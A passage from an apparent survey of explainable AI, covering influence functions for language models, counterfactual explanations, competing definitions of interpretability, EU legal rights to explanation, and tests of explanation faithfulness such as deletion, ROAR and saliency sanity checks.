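Another test, the linear datamodeling score, takes less computation and removes more examples at a time. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to 100 versions of the language model GPT-2, each trained on half of the data. For each version, the test adds up the estimated effects of the missing examples, then checks whether these totals rank the versions in the same order as their actual loss. Hu and colleagues question such tests because the tests rely on effects adding up, which they don't do even for the two copies of (1,1).

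### Tracing what language models learned

For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies found that influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. Two experiments from late 2026 provide more detail.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then trained comparison models without the sentences containing a chosen grammar pattern or fact, and kept only the questions that the full model got right and the comparison model got wrong. If influence functions work, they should rank the removed sentences highly for those questions.

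The results varied greatly with what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, and for facts at most 35%. BM25, an ordinary search method that matches words, reached 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

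Some of the apparent misses were relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences about Paris alone might still make "Paris" a more likely answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain part of the variation.

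Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, invented facts so that they would know which training documents each fact came from. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which returned a constant. TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each function had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented names were easy to match.

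Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. When a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual loss multiplies that token's gradient by 1 - p. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore keeps only 1% of its weight, even if it states the fact in question. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes it with irrelevant words. They removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per function and many misleading ones, a simple gradient method went from finding 1% of the sources to finding all of them. Removing the factor also improved predictions of what retraining would do on a separate set of facts.

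Finding the training documents that state a fact differs from measuring their leave-one-out influence. If 50 documents state the fact, removing one probably changes nothing, so an influence score near zero could be correct for every one of them. The source documents are the better answer for someone who wants to know where a model learned something, but may not be for someone deciding whether to delete a single document.

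### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactuals leave the trained network alone and change its input. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2017. It searches for a new input x' that minimises:

`lambda * (f(x') - target)^2 + distance(x, x')`

The first term penalises missing the target output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. Lambda sets the balance between them, and users raise it until the output is close enough to the target.

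Suppose the small network's output at (1,1) has to fall from 1 to 0.5. This requires x1 + 2*x2 = 0.5, and the nearest point on that line is (0.5, 0). The second input falls by 1 and the first by only 0.5, because x2 has twice the weight. The gradient at (1,1) is zero, so a gradient-based search has to start somewhere else. If the distance term is the squared distance and lambda is below 4.8, the total loss is lowest at (1,1), where the output misses the target.

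Changing how distance is measured can change which input is nearest. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest input is (1, -0.25), which alters only x2. That is simpler to explain, but impossible if x2 can't be negative, as with a number of years. Limiting both inputs to values from 0 to 1 brings the answer back to (0.5, 0).

An input may also have many equally good counterfactuals. For the second small network, `g = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2)`, the inputs (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) all give 0.5 and need the same total change from (1,1). A bank that reports only one of them might leave out the one an applicant could most easily achieve. DiCE, a method that Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020, therefore returns several counterfactuals and favours ones that differ from one another.

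Applicants cannot change some features. If x2 stands for an applicant's past bankruptcies and has to stay at 1, no value of x1 from 0 to 1 lowers the output of f. The applicant should then be told that no available change would help. Some searches should still include features that applicants cannot change, because a result such as "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" could be important evidence of age discrimination, even though it is useless as advice.

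Values that are feasible separately can be unrealistic together. For example, a loan applicant might need a higher salary and the same number of years in the current job, when the only way to earn more is to change jobs. The smallest numerical change is not necessarily the easiest to make, and the bank may have retrained its model by the time the applicant makes the change. With photographs, the nearest input that gets a different label often differs only by invisible noise. Such an input solves the mathematical problem but explains little to a person, so methods for images have to keep the changes visible and realistic.

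### Examples compared with heatmaps

People often prefer explanations that use examples. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to compare explanations for images, text, sound and sensor data. The workers preferred examples from the training data in every area except text sentiment, where they chose LIME's highlighted words. This makes sense because a highlighted word already has a meaning, while a highlighted patch of a photograph may not. But these preferences don't show that the workers understood the model better.

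In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested how well 320 lay people and 11 experts judged image labels with the help of an AI system. Overall, heatmaps helped no more than showing the nearest training photographs. When telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI system alone.

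Similarly, in user tests in Fel's thesis, heatmaps were good enough to expose biases in simple settings but did little to help people understand models in complex ones. Fel suggests that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not what it detects there. A similar photograph can supply some of this missing information, but users still have to guess which shared properties mattered.

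Both comparisons with heatmaps used similar cases, not influential examples or counterfactuals. They support showing people similar photographs, but they are not evidence that influence scores help anyone. Influential examples may even be harder to use. A photograph of a dog can be a correct causal answer to why a network recognised a fish, but the person who asked would probably need another explanation to make sense of it.

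## What it means to explain a network

Some researchers define an explanation as anything that names a true cause, while others also require it to improve someone's understanding. A method can therefore produce explanations under one definition but not another. For example, the photograph of a dog that helped a network recognise a fish counts as an explanation under the first definition, but probably not under the second.

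### Definitions from surveys of the field

Ras and colleagues give the broadest definition. They think defining explanation is worthwhile but leave that to philosophers. Their working definition is "any information" that helps a user understand, and communicate to others, why a model behaves as it does and how it makes individual decisions. This includes reasons for single predictions and facts about training, such as whether a network needs more labelled data.

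They also say that people trust a decision when its rationale is easy to interpret, relates to the user, connects the decision with its context or the user's experience, and reflects the user's own intermediate thinking. A false rationale could meet all four conditions, because none of them requires it to match what the network did.

Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues tighten an earlier definition of interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human. They say explanations should ideally be if-then rules, and the terms should come from knowledge of the subject. For images, suitable terms are patches or visual concepts such as colours and parts, not pixels. For DNA, they are motifs, which are recurring patterns in the sequence. In the small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)`, "if either input is 1, output 1" is a rule, but its terms are understandable only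 if we know what x1 and x2 stand for.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) judges an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary that is meaningful to that person. It is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The two qualities are hard to combine. A list of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete but too long to understand, since the image network ResNet has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture.

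### Answering a person's question

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and describes such answers as contrastive, selected and social.

They are contrastive because someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?" Philosophers call Q the foil. In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods by their features:

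| Animal | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | 0 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | 2 |

If the program labels a picture "bee", a person may ask why it didn't choose "fly". The stinger and the extra wings answer that question, but the six legs are irrelevant because flies have six too. If the person asks about "spider" instead, the legs become a good answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), following the philosopher Peter Lipton, adds that such contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because one needs to know only the difference between the two cases and not every cause. Cynthia Rudin's complaint about the husky photograph fits this account, because nearly identical heatmaps for two labels can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

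Explanations are selected. People rarely expect a full list of causes, so they pick one or two, and Miller warns that cognitive biases influence the choice. Explanations are also social, because in a conversation the explainer considers what the other person already believes. Finally, people find causes more satisfying than statistics. A rejected loan applicant who hears that most people with similar records default still doesn't know why they default.

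Gilpin and colleagues also use why-questions, but suggest that an answer is good enough only when nobody can keep asking why. This standard is too strict for everyday explanations. As Miller points out, the causes of a physical event can go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops.

"Why" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, separates "how come?" from "what for?" Planets are spherical because of physics, whereas ball bearings are spherical because their designers wanted them to roll. Nobody chose the individual weights of a trained network, so asking why a weight has its value may have only a "how come" answer, the history of its training.

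Someone refused a loan may also want to know whether the bank was right to refuse, which Gilpin and colleagues call a "why-should" question. Even a perfect account of the network's computation can't answer this on its own.

### Causes and interventions

The philosopher David Lewis, whom Miller also quotes, held that explaining an event means providing some information about its causal history. The photograph of the dog provides some, so it counts as an explanation. Theories differ on what makes something a cause. On the counterfactual theory, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Interventionists define causation by what happens to E when somebody changes C.

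An experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues suggests that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened without them. Participants watched two balls collide and judged whether the collision had caused one ball to go through a gate or miss it. Eye tracking showed that they followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision. With a network, anyone with access can run the alternative instead of imagining it, by changing an input or an activation and running the network again, as researchers do in activation patching.

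The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave a formal definition of an actual cause. In Miller's informal summary, it has three conditions:

- The cause and the outcome both happened.
- With some other value for the cause, the outcome would not have happened.
- The cause contains nothing irrelevant.

Suppose the small network's inputs can only be 0 or 1. At (1,1), "x1 is 1" fails the second condition because the output stays at 1 when x1 is 0. "x2 is 1" fails for the same reason. "Both inputs are 1" meets all three conditions, so by this summary the pair is the cause. The full definition is more elaborate, and its published versions differ on whether each input is also a cause by itself.

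The result also depends on which changes are possible. If x1 could be -2, the output at (-2,1) would be 0, and "x1 is 1" would pass alone. A causal explanation of a network therefore needs a stated set of interventions, just as an attribution needs a stated baseline.

### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although many papers claimed it for their models. This is Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else the model can tell people. Transparency has three levels:

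- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

This analysis undermines the common belief that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model with thousands of features isn't simulatable, and one that uses heavily processed features isn't decomposable. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. For instance, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age. Lipton notes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. They do explain their decisions,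 so anyone who calls humans interpretable must mean post-hoc interpretability.

Later authors kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites his framework but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. A network with published weights meets this definition but not Lipton's, because nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

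*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If "algorithmically transparent" has Lipton's meaning, the small network is a counterexample, because anyone can simulate it but training might never produce it. If the random starting weights leave the hidden unit off for all four on/off inputs, the gradients of its weights are zero and training changes only the output's bias. With squared error as the loss, the network would end up outputting 0.75 for all four inputs.

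The relation between interpretability and explainability is even less settled. *GFGE* finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers hold that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default, so interpretable models are explainable. Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are interpretable, but that an interpretable model may not be explainable, because its descriptions may be too incomplete to answer questions or pass an audit. Others, including Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, use the words interchangeably. *GFGE* blurs the contrast between the first two positions by saying that the first group treats interpretability as a "prerequisite" for explainability, which is closer to the view of Gilpin and colleagues.

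Researchers can agree on every fact about a network and its explanation but still disagree about what is interpretable, because they define the word differently. Suppose a bank uses LIME to explain its network's decisions. Lipton would call the network interpretable in the post-hoc sense. Rudin would not call it interpretable, since she reserves the word for models that need no separate explanation. Gilpin and colleagues would call LIME's short formula interpretable but incomplete.

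*GFGE* proposes using "interpret" and "explain" for what people do. An analyst interprets evidence about a model, then explains by giving an account of it to someone else, who has to interpret that account in turn. This usage is a useful reminder that two people can draw different conclusions from the same display, but it also gives newcomers another set of definitions to learn.

### Testing the definitions

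The table applies five definitions to four difficult cases. One case is source code as an explanation of the Linux operating system, and the other three are explanations of a network.

| Definition | Linux source code | Published weights | Heatmap | Persuasive but false rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful information (Ras and colleagues) | For some programmers | Rarely | If it helps the user | Not clearly excluded |
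| Rules in understandable terms (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues) | Yes | No | Incomplete | Has the right form |
| Interpretable and complete (Gilpin and colleagues) | Only complete | Only complete | Only interpretable | Only interpretable |
| Contrastive, selected, social answer (Miller) | No | No | Partly | Has the right form but the wrong causes |
| Effects of interventions | People can work them out | People can work them out | Depends on the method | No |

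Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues don't require simulatability, so they count the Linux source code as interpretable. They also count a deep decision tree as interpretable, even if nobody could follow it in their head. This standard makes sense for a maintenance team with months to study a program, but a customer could not do much with it.

Published weights fail their test only because they are not in a vocabulary people understand. A ReLU network already consists of if-then rules, since every ReLU amounts to one, but training produces numbers without the names that programmers give functions and variables in source code. If researchers could reliably label every neuron, weights would become much more like source code, but publishing them still would not answer a particular person's question.

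A heatmap, by contrast, is easy to look at but contains no words. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues consider it an incomplete explanation until a viewer puts its meaning into a sentence. Ras and colleagues warn that practitioners can interpret the same heatmap differently, especially if they don't know which method produced it. A bright region might stand for sensitivity or for contribution, depending on the method. On Lewis's account, a person explains by conveying information, so a heatmap without a caption leaves much of the explaining to the viewer.

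The most serious test is the false rationale, as when the network recognises a gull by the sea but justifies the label with a sentence about the beak. Such a sentence is convincing because of what the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction. People observe a surprising fact, notice that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The label "gull" would be expected if the network relied on the beak, but it would be equally expected if the network relied on the sea. Deciding between the two hypotheses requires rerunning the network with the beak covered, and then with the sea covered.

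Ras and colleagues' definition excludes the false sentence only if a false belief can't count as understanding, which they don't discuss. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues want explanations of a network's actual workings, but their definition describes only an explanation's form and vocabulary. The dispute over attention weights also concerned the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. Lipton compares the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations to hiring and university admissions, where people may disguise discrimination by attributing a decision to "leadership" or "originality".

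Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify a description to increase trust if users can't understand its limits, and worse to design an explanation that hides a system's faults. By this standard, "The output is 1 unless both inputs are 0" is an acceptable description of the small network if the user knows that it applies only to on/off inputs and leaves out what the network does for inputs between 0 and 1.

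### Two correct answers for one output

At (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives the small network's inputs scores of (1/3, 2/3), while the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). Both pairs are "complete" in the sense of the attribution axioms, because they add up to the change in output. Neither is complete in the sense of Gilpin and colleagues, because using the scores to predict the output at (1,0) gives 1/3 or 1/2, when the network outputs 1. The rule "1 unless both inputs are 0" predicts all four on/off outputs correctly and is easier to read than the scores, so an explanation of a network this small can be both readable and complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense.

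Both pairs answer a contrastive question, "Why 1 rather than 0?", with (0,0) as the contrasting case. People usually select only the main cause to report, so they would shorten (1/3, 2/3) to "because of x2". That answer is misleading, even though the scores are correct, because the output stays at 1 when x2 is set to 0. The pair (1/2, 1/2) has no main cause to report.

Switching x1 on raises the output by 1 if x2 is off, but changes nothing if x2 is on. A causal explanation would give these two effects separately. The Shapley value averages them to 1/2, an effect that switching x1 on or off never has. Both pairs of scores are legitimate summaries, but the user would learn more from the separate effects. Either pair counts as an explanation under the definition used by Ras and colleagues if it helps somebody, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

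### What European law requires

Courts have also had to decide what counts as an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interprets the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. An earlier ruling on the German company SCHUFA helps explain why the right covers such a score. Credit scoring counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

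Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how her score was produced. A claim of equal weighting is much like giving the scores (1/2, 1/2) without the network or the baseline. There were also clear signs that the information was wrong, since it showed CK with very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

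The Court of Justice of the European Union compared translations of the GDPR and found that the word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Polish. It treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their view and contest the decision.

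Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough to meet the standard. Publishing the weights would therefore fail. A persuasive but false rationale would also fail, because it doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could explain how far a change in someone's data would have changed the result. For the small network at (1,1), a truthful explanation of this kind would be that switching off either input alone makes no difference. It is harder to see how a company could meet the standard with a deep network whose principles nobody can state concisely.

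A person may also be unable to check a simple explanation. An expert in CK's case wanted her to receive the formula, the values assigned to her data, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the months before and after hers. If a company claims that such details are trade secrets or contain other people's data, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore see the technical details while the person affected receives a shorter account of the decision.

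Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a different right. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring or recruitment, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person made with the system's help, and concerns the whole decision, not just the model. For example, a bank might have to say that an employee rejected an application because of both a low score and the bank's lending limit, and a heatmap of the model's inputs would cover only part of that explanation.

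The status of this right was unclear in late 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The general date of application remained 2 August 2026, but the rules for the listed high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Article 86 formally applies already, because the amended *Article 113* does not postpone it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so people may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

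### One definition or several

Many researchers would like a single definition. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms. In their view, the field lacks "a unified, operational definition". *GFGE* notes that inconsistent terms make it hard to formulate research questions and to compare and evaluate methods. A company could also advertise its product as explainable under whichever definition is easiest to meet.

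Pluralists reply that people ask different questions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) cites the psychologist Denis Hilton, who says a good explanation must be relevant to the focus of the question. Ras and colleagues similarly say that each method's advantages over the others depend on what the user wants to explain.

An example from Lipton shows how much these needs can differ. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Learning that asthma lowers the score gives an engineer a reason to investigate. A doctor deciding whom to treat first needs to know about the aggressive treatment, since giving these patients less care because of the model's prediction could be dangerous. Even a perfect description of the model would leave out this treatment, because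 it is a fact about the hospitals.

It would be hard to write a single definition that suits both people. One broad enough to cover everything they need would be close to "any information" that helps, which excludes very little. One that required an if-then rule would exclude the mislabelled emails that an engineer needs to see to repair a spam filter. Even European law has two standards. The GDPR gives people access to the logic of an automated decision, while Article 86 of the AI Act covers the AI system's part in a wider decision.

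Researchers could make their claims comparable without agreeing on one definition of interpretability for the whole field. Lipton proposes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should state which definition they mean, and that anyone who proposes a post-hoc method should state its objective and show evidence that the method achieves it. For a single explanation, researchers would also need to name the question, the contrasting case, the intended recipient and the inputs for which the explanation holds. It would then be clear that "compared with (0,0), the Shapley value gives each input half of the increase" and "switching off either input alone would change nothing" are both true, but answer different questions about (1,1).

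An engineer, a doctor and a refused customer may need different facts, but a false rationale won't tell any of them how the network reached its output. Even a true explanation can fail if the recipient misreads it. *GFGE* treats understanding as an empirical matter, so researchers have to check what each recipient has understood.

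## How a method's ability to explain is measured

Some researchers test whether an explanation accurately describes the network, while others test whether people find it convincing or can use it. A method can do well on one test and badly on another, so a claim that it explains a network means little unless the reader knows how this was measured.

### Four properties that can come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager call it fidelity, define it as agreement with the network's outputs, and consider it arguably the most important property. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) defines it more strictly as accuracy about the model's internal decision process. For example, a decision tree for "x1 or x2" gives the same outputs as the network `f = 1 -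 ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)`, at least when the inputs are 0 or 1, so it meets the first definition. It doesn't meet the second because it doesn't show how the network computes those outputs.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Stability is how little it changes when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as faint noise. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's outputs with the explanation's help. This is the word's usual meaning in evaluation, though Lipton used it for models that a person can work through by hand.

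Any two of these properties can come apart:

| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Faithfulness | A network recognises a gull by the sea behind it but writes a sentence about the beak |
| Faithfulness | Stability | Gradient times input gives (0.33, 0.66) at (0.33, 0.33) but (0, 0) at (0.34, 0.34) |
| Faithfulness | Simulatability | The gradient at (1,1) is correctly (0, 0), which doesn't help anyone predict the output at (0,0) |
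| Plausibility | Stability | A convincing heatmap moves from a dog's head to its tail when someone adds faint noise |
| Simulatability | Plausibility | "Photographs with a watermark get the label 'horse'" predicts the labels well but sounds absurd |
| Stability | Simulatability | "x2 has the larger weight" is the same for every input and predicts no output |

More stability isn't always better. Between (0.33, 0.33) and (0.34, 0.34), the network's slope drops to zero but the scores from Integrated Gradients hardly change, so someone who wants to know the slope needs the unstable explanation.

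### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without a system's explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones that people have written for the same task. These studies test whether an explanation serves its actual purpose, but experts' time is expensive.

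In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output for an input (forward simulation), or saying what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation). Choosing the better explanation mainly measures plausibility, because people can choose without knowing what the model does.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a score, such as the number of rules in an explanation, and use it as a stand-in for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model or score being used. It may also suit immature methods, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They left open which scores are good stand-ins for which real tasks, and proposed finding out by building a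 large table of how well each method works for each task, though each cell would require a study in a real application.

### Deleting features

The most common automated test of faithfulness deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest:

1. Rank the input's features by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with an uninformative value, such as zero, grey or a blurred patch, and run the network again.
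3. Repeat with the next feature until none are left.
4. Plot the outputs. The faster they fall, the better the ranking.

An insertion test reverses this by starting from an empty input and adding the highest-ranked features first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. Ras and colleagues describe an early deletion test by Samek and colleagues, in which heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) beat those from gradients and deconvolution.

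At (1,1) in the small network, deleting the inputs in either order gives the outputs 1, 1, 0, so the test gives the same result whether a method ranks x1 or x2 first. The test works better at (0.2, 0.2), where the inputs are not redundant. Deleting x2 first gives 0.6, 0.2, 0, while deleting x1 first gives 0.6, 0.4, 0, so the test correctly gives a better score to a method that ranks x2 first.

Redundancy can also hide a real mistake. Suppose the network has a third input, x3, that it ignores, and all three inputs are 1.

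| Ranking | Outputs in the deletion test | Outputs in the insertion test |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The deletion test gives the same result whether the useless input comes first or second, and the insertion test gives the same result whether it comes second or last. Distinguishing all three rankings therefore requires both tests. Oliva and Lago-Fernández regard insertion and deletion as two views of the same thing and use only deletion, which loses information in a case like this one.

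Their own score compares the damage from deleting the highest-ranked features with the damage from deleting the rest:

`score at k = k/100 * (performance without the bottom k% - performance without the others) / original performance`

With two inputs and k = 50, deleting either input at (1,1) leaves the output at 1, so both rankings score 0. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that Integrated Gradients did best overall across tables, texts and images.

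### Removing and retraining

Like LIME's altered copies, inputs with deleted features are unlike the training data, so they may confuse a network even if the missing features were unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in image networks. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in test photographs with the average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall occurred because the altered photographs were unlike the first network's training data, not because information was lost.

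Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel of every training and test photograph with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, in separate versions for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each version.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test photographs. A larger fall means a better method.

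The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the informative features last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone, which is correct because the first 12 features removed were uninformative.

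They then tested 18 methods and variants on three large collections of photographs. Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than random selection at finding informative pixels, and often worse. These three methods also did no better than a filter that marks edges in a picture and ignores the network. Averaging scores over noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random selection: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

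Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained networks are not the network that produced the explanations. A new network may learn to use pixels that the original ignored, so ROAR partly measures what the data contain. They also noted that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone. They expected a sudden drop in accuracy to reveal such sets, but the drop doesn't always occur. Suppose a network has to learn "x1 or x2" from the four combinations of on/off inputs. With either feature removed, it can be right on at most three of the four, and with both removed, it can still be right on three by always answering 1. ROAR therefore gives accuracies of 100%, 75% and 75% whichever feature is ranked first, so retraining doesn't solve the problem at (1,1).

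Later research found that the shape of the removed area also affects ROAR scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved one method's ROAR result just by smoothing its heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) studied the effect systematically. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, but removing a random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. Neither choice uses information about the network, yet the rectangle gets a much higher ROAR score.

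Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps from several methods, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 settings and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a successor to ROAR that, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), avoids 99% of the computation needed for retraining. The gains from blurring cast doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels.

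Song and colleagues also prove that ROAR can score an uninformative heatmap higher than an informative one. In their example, the correct label depends only on x1, but a badly trained network relies on x2. A faithful explanation marks x2. Removing x2 doesn't lower accuracy, because a retrained network can still use x1. An explanation that always marks x1, whatever the network does, therefore gets the better score.

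Song and colleagues' argument about blurring is less conclusive. They point out that blurring can't add information about the network, so a better score after blurring is not evidence of a more informative heatmap. But a heatmap can improve without gaining information. Reversing the worst possible ranking, for example, produces the best one, although both contain the same information. Blurring might likewise improve a ranking by removing noise. The random rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR because there is nothing in them to improve. Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they advise against ranking methods by it alone and recommend reporting how blurry the heatmaps are.

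### Randomising the network

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step, it measures how similar a new heatmap is to the original. The label test shuffles the labels of the training data, trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. For example, if the explanations for a network that diagnoses CT scans stay the same when it is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

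Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several groups of layers, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

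When the hidden unit's weights in the small network change from -1 and -2 to -3 and -1, the gradient at (0.2, 0.2) changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1), so it passes the test at that input. At (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) for both networks, so it would appear to fail. Guided backpropagation fails at every input because it gives (0, 0) regardless of the hidden unit's weights.

Critics responded that a method can fail these tests for reasons other than ignoring the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a heatmap of a random network may highlight the digit just as a good heatmap would, because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ, and both gradients and guided backpropagation passed. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the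 heatmaps by eye from example images, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned can mislead.

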